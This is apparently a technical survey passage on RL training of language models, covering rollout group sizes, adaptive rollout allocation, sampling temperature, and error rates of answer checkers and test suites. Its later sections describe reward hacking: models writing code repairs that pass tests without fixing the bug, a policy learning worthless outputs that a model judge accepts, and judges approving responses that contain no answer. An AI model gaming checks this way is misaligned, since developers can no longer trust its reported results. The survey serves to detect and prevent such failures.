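A problem with a 50% pass rate needs about 10 rollouts to reach 95% of the full update, while one with a 5% pass rate needs about 70. (The approximation gives 53 for the harder problem because it is less accurate at low pass rates.) With only 8 rollouts, the harder problem gets 54% of its full update.

A larger group is also more likely to contain a correct answer to a hard problem. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 512 answers nearly always includes one.

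An experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps to separate these benefits. They trained with groups of 64 and 256 answers, then tried a mixture in which they sampled 256 answers, calculated advantages from all of them, and trained on a random 64. The mixture has the large group's precise baseline but learns from only as many answers as the small group. It did about as well as plain groups of 64, and the full groups of 256 did better than both, so a steadier baseline helped very little at this size. Cheng and colleagues conclude that large groups help through broader exploration. However, averaging the update over four times as many answers also makes it less noisy, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from exploration.

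### What it costs

Every extra rollout on one problem leaves fewer for other problems or for later updates. Suppose a team can afford $2^{20}$ rollouts, or about 1.05 million, which is a fifth of what DeepSeek-R1-Zero used. It has 5,000 training problems and puts 32 in each batch:

| | 8 rollouts per problem | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per update | 256 | 2,048 | 16,384 |
| Updates | 4,096 | 512 | 64 |
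| Passes through the 5,000 problems | 26 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Groups with mixed results, if every pass rate is 5% | 44,100 | 15,800 | 2,050 |
| Correct rollouts, if every pass rate is 5% | 52,400 | 52,400 | 52,400 |

If the policy doesn't improve, as assumed in the last row, group size doesn't affect how many correct answers the model produces. Sampling in small groups even produces more mixed groups in total. A large group is more likely to contain a rare success only because it includes more attempts at that problem. Spreading the same number of attempts over several visits would produce just as many successes.

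The number of updates, by contrast, is 64 times smaller with groups of 512 than with groups of 8, and the run with groups of 512 ends before the model has seen half of the problems. Larger batches allow a higher learning rate, but not enough to make up the difference. Cheng and colleagues found that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so the run with groups of 512 can take steps only 8 times as large. More frequent updates also mean that more of the rollouts come from an improved policy, which finds correct answers more often.

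At this budget, sampling 512 answers per problem is clearly wasteful. Choosing between 8 and 64 is harder because it depends on how much a steadier update helps, and finding that out requires an experiment.

### The *IsoCompute* experiments

Cheng and colleagues used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide a budget of $C=B_p\cdot n\cdot M$ rollouts, where $B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of rollouts per problem and $M$ the number of batches. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tried values of $B_p$ from 32 to 1,024 and of $n$ from 8 to 2,048, as far as the hardware allowed. The easy training set had 6,000 problems that the model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and the hard set had 5,000 that it solved at most once in 16 attempts. For each set, they held back 300 similar problems for testing.

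With 32 problems per batch, they trained one run for each group size and fitted a curve of test score against compute. At any budget, the highest of these curves shows the best group size. They found that:

- Small groups learned fastest at first but levelled off early.
- Larger groups overtook them as the budget grew, so the best $n$ rose with compute.
- The best $n$ eventually stopped rising. On the easy set it levelled off at 512, and groups of up to 2,048 brought no further gain.
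- On the hard set it levelled off at a smaller size, and groups of 512 ended with a lower score.

Smaller groups can work better on hard problems, even though a hard problem needs more attempts before one succeeds. Many problems in the hard set stay unsolved even with hundreds of attempts, so a large group wastes all of its attempts on them. Smaller groups allow more updates on the problems where the model can make progress.

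The best group size also depends on what the engineer wants to improve. Besides average accuracy, Cheng and colleagues measured how many problems the model solved at least once in four attempts (best@4) and how many it solved all four times (worst@4). Large groups mostly improved worst@4 on easy problems, making the model more reliable, and best@4 on hard problems, widening the range of problems it could solve. The two goals conflicted on problems that the starting model had failed 128 times. Very large groups raised best@4 on these problems, but worst@4 was highest with groups of 64 and could be lower with groups of 256.

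**Rollouts or problems?** In the runs described so far, a larger group also meant a larger batch, and larger batches raise the performance ceiling by themselves, as Khatri and colleagues found. Two further comparisons suggest that batch size isn't the whole explanation. When Cheng and colleagues held the total batch constant on the easy set, they still got the best results from larger groups in long runs and from more problems per batch in short ones. They also compared how far the test score moved when they changed one quantity and left the other alone:

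| | Changing rollouts per problem | Changing problems per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Hard set | 3.1% | 2.2% |

On easy problems, the group size clearly mattered more. On hard ones, the two effects were similar in size, and with a constant total batch size, the best group size varied irregularly as training got longer. Too few problems per batch also made training on the hard set unstable.

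**Interference.** If there were only one training problem, theory would favour small groups. In a simplified model, the expected gap to the best possible policy after $t$ updates is at most of the order of

$$\frac{a}{n\,t}+\frac{b}{t},$$

where $a$ reflects the noise in the updates and $b$ does not depend on the noise. Doubling the number of updates halves both terms, but doubling the group size halves only the first, so a team should always prefer more updates.

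Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between this theory and their results to interference, which means that an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. They compared final pass rates on the training problems after runs with groups of 8 and of 128, at equal compute. With groups of 8, the model solved many problems in the easy set nearly every time, but its pass rate on others fell close to zero, even though it had solved each of these at least 30% of the time before training. Progress was more even with groups of 128. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that uneven progress holds small groups back.

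The best $n$ rose with compute on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B too, and also when Cheng and colleagues replaced GRPO with PPO or CISPO. But the best values differed between models. On easy problems, both of these models' test scores stopped improving or got worse at groups of 128. Dataset size also mattered. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best $n$ levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. An engineer can therefore expect the best group size to grow with the compute budget, but 512 may not be the best choice for a different model or dataset.

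They advise tuning the group size first, then choosing the smallest number of problems per batch that trains stably, and spending the rest of the budget on updates.

### Sweeps over moderate sizes

Khatri and colleagues tested group sizes with the ScaleRL recipe and found almost no effect. They always used 768 rollouts per update, so larger groups meant fewer problems:

| Rollouts per problem | Problems per batch | Fitted ceiling $A$ | Steepness $B$ | Midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ (GPU-hours) |
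|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 16 | 48 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 24 | 32 | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
| 32 | 24 | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |

The ceilings for groups of 8 and 16 differ by 0.025, slightly more than the margin of error of 0.02, but there is no trend because the ceiling falls again at 24. The researchers also chose the rest of the recipe using groups of 16, which may favour that size a little. They call the division between problems and rollouts a second-order choice at this batch size, and expect that clearer differences might appear with batches above 2,000.

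Tan and colleagues tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 on Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters. For the same number of training problems, groups of 32 gave the best results, but those runs used eight times as many rollouts as the runs with groups of 4. At equal compute, small groups did best on small budgets and large groups did best on larger ones. This agrees with the *IsoCompute* result, though over a much narrower range.

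### Can two rollouts be enough?

A group needs at least two answers to give a signal. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *It Takes Two* that GRPO with pairs kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with groups of 16, while using 12.5% of the rollouts and 21% of the training time.

Two rollouts per problem give a noisy estimate of the pass rate $p$, but the noise averages out over many pairs. If one rollout is correct and the other is wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1. If both get the same reward, both advantages are 0. A correct rollout has a wrong partner with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. Similarly, the average advantage of a wrong rollout is $-p$. These averages equal the reward minus the true pass rate. They are not divided by the standard deviation, so training with pairs also removes the extra weight that GRPO otherwise gives to very hard and very easy problems.

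Sampling answers in pairs also does not waste more rollouts than sampling them in groups of eight. On problems with a 5% pass rate, a thousand rollouts give about 48 pairs or 42 groups of eight that contain both correct and incorrect answers.

Wu and colleagues also offer a reason why such a small group can give a usable signal. Correct and wrong answers to the same problem share features such as wording and format, so subtracting one answer's update direction from the other's cancels part of what they share. If the two directions have a correlation of $\rho$, the best possible subtraction leaves only $1-\rho^2$ of the variance, or 36% for a correlation of 0.8. GRPO always subtracts one direction in full, which is not quite the best choice. If both directions vary equally, full subtraction reduces the noise only when the correlation is above one half.

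However, the share of rollouts is exactly 2/16, so both runs must have presented the same number of problems, and the run with pairs stopped after an eighth of the sampling. The comparison shows that pairs are efficient at small sampling budgets, but not that they would reach the same score as groups of 16 if both runs continued until they levelled off. The 98.1% is also a share of the final score, which includes what the model could do before training. If a model started at 40% and reached 60% with groups of 16, 98.1% of that score would be 58.9%, so the run with pairs would have lost about 6% of the improvement.

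### Groups of 512

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, tested the other extreme on a model that had apparently stopped improving. Their starting point was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from Nvidia that had already gone through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning with groups of 16. They continued its training once with the old group size and once with groups of 512:

| Rollouts per problem | Further rollouts (millions) | Further hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning puzzles |
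|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | 61.7 | 52.0 | 61.3 |
| 16 | 4.4 | 56 | 62.1 | 52.3 | 62.1 |
| 16 | 10.4 | 134 | 62.0 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| 512 | 11.2 | 98 | 62.6 | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 20.0 | 174 | 63.0 | 54.2 | 63.1 |

Scores in mathematics and on puzzles rose slightly and then fell with groups of 16, while all three scores kept rising with groups of 512. The larger groups also saved time, because 62% of rollouts survived the filter for zero-variance groups, up from 41%, and the GPUs generated 72 rollouts per second instead of 37 by spending less time waiting for data from memory.

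The gains are small, however. After about 140 hours of training each, the two methods differed by an average of 0.33 percentage points on more than 10,000 test questions. Liu and colleagues report that this difference is highly statistically significant, but their test only accounts for variation between questions, not for how much the result would change if they trained both models again.

The run with groups of 512 also had batches eight times as large, even though it used 128 problems per update instead of 512, and a learning rate 2.8 times as high. Larger batches alone raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. They may also explain much of the gain in speed, since how busy a GPU stays depends mainly on how many rollouts it generates at the same time.

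To explain why wide groups should help, Liu and colleagues analyse a simplified model with a single choice among many tokens. Answers that appear in the sample always push the policy in the right direction. But raising or lowering their probability also shifts the probability of answers that did not appear, and some correct ones may lose. For an answer with probability $p$, the expected size of this side effect is proportional to

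$$p^2(1-p)^n.$$

At $p=0.01$, the factor $(1-p)^n$ is 0.85 for 16 rollouts and 0.006 for 512, so in this model the side effect nearly disappears with 512 rollouts. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens, no correct token became less likely when the sample was large. But a real solution is a sequence of thousands of tokens, and even 512 rollouts cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. At best, the argument applies to broad approaches to a problem, not to individual solutions.

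### Why the studies disagree

Differences in budget explain most of the conflict between the results for groups of 2 and groups of 512. Wu and colleagues stopped their run with groups of 2 early, when small groups are at their best. Liu and colleagues started from a point where small groups had stopped helping. In the *IsoCompute* experiments, both situations appear as different parts of the same curve.

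Khatri and colleagues saw so little effect from changing the group size partly because they tested a narrow range. Their largest group was only four times the size of their smallest, and using it meant fitting a quarter as many problems in the batch, which any benefit from the larger group had to offset. Cheng and colleagues tested a 256-fold range of group sizes and usually let the batch grow with the group.

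**The metric** also explains some of the disagreement between studies. A study that measures average accuracy on moderately difficult problems will recommend a different group size from one that counts how many hard problems the model can solve at least once. Comparing runs by the number of problems presented, as in one of Tan and colleagues' analyses, always favours larger groups because it ignores the extra compute they use.

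For a first run, 8 or 16 rollouts per problem is sensible, and Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that tuning the number within this range isn't worthwhile. If the score levels off while there is compute left, the team can sample more rollouts per problem and continue from the same checkpoint. Liu and colleagues' results support this, at least as an easy thing to try before giving up on a run. Starting with very large groups of rollouts makes sense only for a team that already knows it will train for a long time.

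### Giving some problems more rollouts

So far, every problem in a batch has had the same number of rollouts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) shows how this wastes rollouts, using an example of two questions with eight rollouts each. The model fails the harder question all eight times and learns nothing from those attempts, while the easier question gets more rollouts than it needs. Moving some rollouts from the easier question to the harder one could improve the result without increasing the total. Knapsack RL (2025) also replaces the uniform budget with an adaptive one.

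Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Spend Rollouts*, describe a method called HORA that decides within each training step where the rollouts should go. With an average budget of 32 rollouts per problem, it works as follows:

1. The model makes 8 trial attempts at every problem in the batch.
2. The program estimates each problem's pass rate. If $c$ of the 8 attempts were correct, the estimate is $(c+1)/10$. A problem with no success therefore counts as having a pass rate of about 10%, not zero, which keeps it in the running for more attempts. Around this estimate, the program uses a full probability distribution, the Beta distribution with $\alpha=1+c$ and $\beta=9-c$.
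3. It calculates the "hit utility" of further rollouts, which is the probability that at least one of them will be correct. The first extra rollout adds $M_0=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and each later one adds less:

$$M_{\ell+1}=M_\ell\cdot\frac{\beta+\ell}{\alpha+\beta+\ell+1}.$$

4. It gives the next rollout to the problem where it adds most, and repeats this until it has used up the remaining budget of 24 rollouts per problem.
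5. The model writes the extra rollouts. The program combines them with the trial attempts, computes the advantages for each group, and gives every problem the same weight in the loss whatever its group size.

For a batch of just three problems, with 72 extra rollouts to distribute, the rule gives:

| Correct among 8 trial attempts | Estimated pass rate | Extra rollouts | Final group size |
|---|---|---|---|
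| 0 | 10% | 57 | 65 |
| 4 | 50% | 11 | 19 |
| 8 | 90% | 4 | 12 |

The problem with no success starts with the lowest utility, but its utility also falls most slowly. After a few rollouts on the other two problems, another correct answer is almost certain for both, so nearly all the remaining budget goes to the problem with no success.

The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B. Problems with no success in the trial attempts made up 15% of the total and received 58% of the extra rollouts. On average, each of these problems got 104 more attempts, of which 3.6 were correct. Problems with eight successes made up 51% of the total and received 12% of the extra rollouts. Hit utility doesn't quite suit them, because another correct answer adds nothing to a group that is already all correct. Such a group needs a wrong answer, which the extra rollouts sometimes produce by accident.

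Wang and colleagues compared HORA with a uniform 32 rollouts per problem, so both methods used the same number of rollouts. The results in percent:

| Model | Test | Before training | Uniform | HORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | MATH-500, average accuracy | 46.5 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| | AIME 2025, pass@1024 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH-500, average accuracy | 27.6 | 59.9 | 59.1 |
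| | AIME 2025, pass@1024 | 56.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500, average accuracy | 41.9 | 70.8 | 73.9 |
| | AIME 2025, pass@1024 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 |

Average accuracy improved only for the largest model. Pass@k, the basis of the main claim, rose in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. This consistency is encouraging, but the gains on AIME 2025 amount to one or two problems out of 30. Every AIME answer is also a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would solve 64% of the problems on average. A higher pass@1024 may therefore mean only that the model's wrong answers have become more varied.

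Other allocation rules did worse than HORA in the same code on the 3-billion-parameter model. VIP, which chooses group sizes to minimise the noise in the updates, reached a pass@1024 of 60.0%. DARS, which adds rollouts to hard problems on a fixed schedule, reached 50.0%, perhaps because its schedule doesn't always use the whole budget. A simpler rule that gave all the extra rollouts to problems with no success averaged 56.1% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 59.1% for HORA.

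HORA also needs a fairly large number of rollouts per problem. With an average of 16, including 8 trial attempts, its pass@1024 was no better than with uniform allocation. With two rounds of sampling, a training step took 7% longer on the 3-billion-parameter model and slightly less time on the larger one. A team that already samples 32 or more rollouts per problem could reasonably try adaptive allocation, particularly if it wants the model to solve more hard problems at least once, but the evidence for better average accuracy is weak.

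### Training on only some of the rollouts

Another way to save compute is to generate many rollouts but train on only some of them. Choosing them at random brought no benefit in Cheng and colleagues' experiment with 256 and 64 rollouts, so the selection has to be more careful.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) derives a reason to prefer balanced subsets. If a subset has $c$ correct and $m$ wrong rollouts of equal length, the squared size of GRPO's update is proportional to

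$$\frac{c\,m}{(c+m)^2},$$

which is largest when $c=m$. Suppose 4 of 32 rollouts are correct. Training on all of them gives a factor of 0.109. Training on the 4 correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones gives 0.25, so the update is about 1.5 times as large and the optimiser has to process only a quarter of the rollouts.

A higher learning rate would also produce a larger update, so a larger update is not necessarily better. The average direction of 4 wrong answers is noisier than that of 28. Balancing also gives every problem the same factor whatever its pass rate, which changes the relative weight of hard and easy problems.

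Down-sampling also saves a limited amount of compute, because the model still has to generate every rollout. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, 64 of the 80 GPUs generated rollouts and 16 trained the model, so even eliminating training entirely would have freed only a fifth of the hardware. Down-sampling is more useful when training is the bottleneck, for example when long rollouts don't fit into the memory of a small system.

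### Sampling temperature

A group is useful only if its rollouts differ, and the sampling temperature controls how much they do. If the model gives token $v$ a score of $z_v$, it draws that token with probability

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the program uses the model's probabilities as they are, and a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

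A simplified example shows why neither extreme works. Suppose a solution depends on one decisive step, where the model picks the right approach 10% of the time at $T=1$. The solution also has 1,000 routine tokens, each right with probability 0.999. Every choice is between one right and one wrong token.

| Temperature | Right approach | No slip in the routine tokens | Pass rate | Chance of mixed results among 8 rollouts |
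|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5% | 99% | 2.5% | 18% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 37% | 3.7% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 4% | 0.6% | 5% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model hardly ever tries the right approach. At 1.2, it tries it more often but usually spoils the solution with a careless mistake. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the best temperature may be higher than the example suggests, and it will differ between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that test scores are also sensitive to temperature.

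The best sampling temperature for training may differ from the best one for testing, because training benefits from varied attempts, while average accuracy on a test depends on reliable ones. Tan and colleagues sampled at 1.0 during training and 0.7 during evaluation, and Cheng and colleagues trained at 0.6 throughout. Neither study varied the training temperature, but both found that the best group size grows with the budget, so this pattern does not seem to depend on one particular temperature.

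Before training, an engineer can choose a temperature with little compute by sampling answers to a few hundred problems at several temperatures and counting the groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. The check is worth repeating during training because the policy's entropy tends to fall. If the temperature is not 1, the training program also has to apply it when computing token probabilities. Otherwise the ratio of new to old probability differs from 1 even before the policy has changed.

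## How are answers checked, and how often is the check wrong?

Verifiers sometimes mark rollouts incorrectly, which the calculations so far have ignored. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often more than a tenth of them. Test suites for code more often accept wrong programs, and language models used as judges also lean towards accepting. Error rates vary so much with the software, its settings and the problems that engineers have to measure them for each project.

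### From a rollout to a reward

A checker for mathematical answers works in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** It finds the final answer, usually in a box or after an agreed phrase. This step matters more than it seems. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies from October 2026, report that the extraction rule alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.
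2. **Normalisation.** It removes spaces, units and punctuation that don't affect the meaning, and rewrites common variants in one standard form.
3. **Comparison.** It compares the result with the reference answer as text, as a number or as a formula. A numerical comparison usually allows a small tolerance. A symbolic one subtracts one formula from the other and tests whether the difference simplifies to zero.

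Suppose the reference answer is 1/2. Simple versions of the three comparisons, with a numerical tolerance of 0.01%, give different verdicts:

| Model's answer | Text | Number | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 0.5 | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 0.49999 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| one half | rejects | rejects | rejects |

If the correct answer is 1/2, text comparison wrongly rejects 0.5, and numerical comparison wrongly accepts 0.49999. Both methods reject a correct answer written in words, such as "one half". Many checkers therefore try several comparisons in turn and accept an answer that passes any of them.

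Tolerance can cause errors with whole numbers too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that allowed a relative error of 0.01%. It rejected all off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because 1 is exactly 0.01% of 10,000. Comparing whole numbers exactly avoids this problem.

### Two kinds of error

The false-positive rate $e_+$ is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate $e_-$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. Many studies instead report recall, which is $1-e_-$, and precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Precision depends on the problems as well as the verifier. If a share $p$ of rollouts is truly correct, the share of rewards that goes to wrong answers is

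$$\frac{(1-p)\,e_+}{(1-p)\,e_++p\,(1-e_-)}.$$

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers ($e_+$) and rejects 14% of correct ones ($e_-$), wrong answers receive about 1% of the rewards when half of the rollouts are correct, but 18% when only one in twenty is. A verifier that rewards almost only correct answers on medium problems can therefore be unreliable on hard ones.

### Rules for mathematics

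Xin measured false negatives without any human labelling. The method takes a reference answer, rewrites it in a way that cannot change its meaning, and gives the result to the checker, so every rejection is certainly an error. Four configurations, two of them settings of Hugging Face's library math-verify, gave these results:

| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text comparison after normalisation | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
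| Text, then number, then formula | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| math-verify, reading LaTeX formulas | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| math-verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The second checker rejected no correct answers but crashed or timed out on an eighth of them. In training, a crash usually gets no reward, so it has the same effect as a rejection but needs a different fix.

Plain text comparison is not necessarily the best checker, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is meant to handle, and about half of the rewrites changed only spaces and punctuation. Such changes caused 93% of the rejections in math-verify's LaTeX mode, so removing stray line breaks and full stops before calling the library would prevent most of its errors. On all other rewrites, the LaTeX mode rejected about 3%, while text comparison rejected about 5%. Text comparison has more trouble when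 the mathematical form changes, and it rejected 25% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals.

The table is a poor guide to how often a checker fails in practice, because real models don't produce these variants in equal numbers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule checkers on actual model answers to problems from four training sets. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference, and these agreed closely with human verdicts on a sample of 1,000. On answers from the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, all three checkers had precision above 99%, but their average recall was only 86%, falling to 78% on the Skywork-OR1 problems. General science answers were harder still to check, and math-verify recognised only 47% of the correct ones.

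Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models can solve and whose answers are harder to compare. A checker that works well for one model may therefore reject a larger share of correct answers from a stronger one.

In *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a rule checker wrongly rejected roughly 10% of correct answers, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found. A 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model answered the roughly 250,000 problems in Big-Math four times each. The checker rejected 226,000 of these answers, but 38.5% of the rejected answers, about 87,000, were correct. These wrongly rejected answers made up about 9% of all answers. The abstract presents the much higher 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejections.

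The most common cause of these errors was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. The errors cluster by problem, because a reference answer the checker can't handle affects every rollout on that problem. The problem may then look impossible even if the model solves it every time.

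### Unit tests

For code, the verifier runs the program on the stored tests in an isolated environment and stops it if it exceeds a time limit. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so a wrong program gets a reward of 1 whenever no test exposes its mistake.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how often the check is wrong on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Of the programs from an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. But the extended tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in one set of training runs but failed the extended tests, and could confirm that 48% were wrong. In many of the other cases, an extended test rejected correct code or used an input that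 the task did not allow.

The errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Sampling 16 programs per task before training revealed at least one doubtful program on 77 of the 250 training tasks. During training, 46% of the rewards on these tasks went to programs that failed the extended tests, compared with 2% on the other tasks. Gupta and Joshi note that repairing only the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives.

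Larger programming tasks leave more room for error. SWE-bench Verified consists of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that a repair must pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write repairs that would pass without solving the problem. On 22.4% of 49 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found one that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference repair. The newer Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. These figures show how many test suites have a gap that a determined search can find, and they depend on who is searching. (Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5%, from an earlier version of the audit.)

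Ordinary attempts produce fewer false positives. Rajan also examined 873 repairs used to train an open coding agent. All had passed their tests, and Rajan chose only repairs that differed from the reference. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong, and other models judged between 6.4% and 10.5% wrong. In a second training set, the rate was 5.4%.

Test suites can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks rejected correct solutions. Having a model write more tests can make this worse, since 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to close gaps rejected the reference repair. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it examines and who wrote it than on whether it uses rules, tests or a model. Every new test should at least accept a known correct solution before it affects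 the reward.

### Proof checkers

Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, has a small core program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But someone first has to translate the problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is right.

A careless translation into Lean can change what a problem means. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. A translation may also include conditions that contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows and a trivial proof earns the reward. Leaving out a condition can make the statement false, so that no proof exists and no model can earn the reward.

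In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five collections of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal proof of the defect. Many problems appear in several variants and many warnings may be harmless, so these numbers are not error rates. Separately, a bug in older versions of Lean, since fixed, let at least three invalid proofs by a DeepSeek model appear to succeed.

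### Model judges

When no program can compare the answers, a language model can read the question, the reference answer and the response, and decide whether the response matches the reference. This handles words, units and unusual notation, but it takes more compute and introduces new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. They also cite a stricter judge, a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

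Judges can approve responses that contain no real answer. Huang and colleagues tested judges that write out their reasoning before the verdict and found this weakness in all of them, though its extent varied widely. Larger judges were usually more resistant. Judges trained to give only a verdict were much more robust, probably because they produce no intermediate reasoning for a response to influence.

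A judge can also give a graded score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, do not simply take the score that the judge writes. They average over all possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one:

$$R=\sum_{g=1}^{G}P(v_g)\,\phi(v_g),$$

where $v_g$ is one of $G$ possible scores and $\phi(v_g)$ its numerical value. They tested how often the judge preferred a successful attempt at a computer task to a failed one. Going from one score level to 20 raised this from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 repeated judgements, or combining three separate criteria, brought it to a similar level.

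Using the graded score as the reward for GRPO on mathematics made training only about 1.1 times as efficient. The score gives different rewards to rollouts that are all wrong, so fewer groups have zero variance. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even meaningless differences between scores become full-sized advantages.

### Why error rates change during training

Researchers usually measure a verifier on a fixed set of stored responses. During training, the policy that produces the responses keeps changing, and the verifier influences those changes. Answers in a form that the verifier recognises become more common, which lowers the false-negative rate. Training also reinforces wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which can raise the false-positive rate. Even if both rates stay the same, precision changes with the pass rate, as the formula above shows.

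On Big-Math, the rule checker wrongly rejected about 9% of the stored answers. When Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 5,000 of the harder problems, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts. Training itself may explain only part of the increase, because the model and the selection of problems also differed.

Huang and colleagues saw a more serious change with a small R1-Distill model that they fine-tuned as a judge. On stored answers that the rule checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. In training, however, the reward began to rise far above the level implied by GPT-4o's verdicts after about 450 steps, because the policy had learned to produce worthless responses that the judge accepted. The original model was less accurate on stored answers but did not show this problem in the same experiment. A stored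 test set contains few such responses because its answers don't come from a policy trained against the judge.

Error rates don't always rise during training. In Zhang's experiments with short programs, the share of rewards that went to false positives stayed flat or fell over 400 steps, and the tasks that looked doubtful before training were mostly the ones that caused errors later. Gupta and Joshi point out that little direct evidence shows how error rates change during training for checkers that have a reference answer. The clearest measurements come from a judge that had no reference answer and was not used in any training. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them got stronger.

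The reward curve rises whether the policy solves more problems or finds more errors that the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available to the training program is not enough, in general, to reveal accepted errors, so someone has to check correctness separately. Huang and colleagues did this by sampling answers to 1,000 training problems at every checkpoint and comparing the verifier's verdicts with GPT-4o's.

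### Testing a verifier before training

Most errors take much less compute to find before training than during it. The first test needs only the reference answers. The engineer rewrites them in equivalent forms, as Xin did, runs them through the checker, and counts rejections and crashes separately. The test runs on ordinary processors and exposes formatting errors that take minutes to fix.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compared lenient and strict checkers on deliberately wrong answers, without using a GPU. A mathematics checker that accepted the first matching number anywhere in the response passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. For code, the number of wrong programs accepted fell from 55 of 100 to 26 when the checker stopped treating printed text as the program's result,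 and to zero with hidden tests. Ray designed these cases to expose particular bugs, so they show which repairs help but not how often the bugs matter.

In the same study, math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and a stricter checker accepted none, but the stricter checker could read only 76% of all the responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. Both accepted all 40 correct answers in the test, though the stricter checker might have rejected some if the correct answers had been more varied.

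The engineer should then run both versions of the checker on real answers from the model about to be trained, such as the rollouts already sampled to estimate difficulty. Wherever the two verdicts differ, at least one checker is wrong, so reading these cases finds errors much faster than reading a random sample. The comparison can't find errors that both checkers share, such as a wrong reference answer. For code, the same comparison means running the original and the extended tests on 16 programs per task, as Zhang did. Larger repositories need more work, but Rajan's checks of 49 SWE-bench tasks cost only $14.36 in model fees, and the tests took a few hours to run.

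Estimating a verifier's error rates requires a small labelled sample with enough of both correct and wrong answers. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) uses a balanced sample because a random one may contain few of the rarer kind. If the verifier accepts none of $N$ wrong answers, its false-positive rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong answers, all of which the verifier must reject.

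### Combining rules with a judge

Since rules rarely accept wrong answers but reject many correct ones, a natural combination is to use the rules first and ask a judge only about the answers they reject. Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both tested this with judges of 1.5 billion parameters. Scores are averages over several mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

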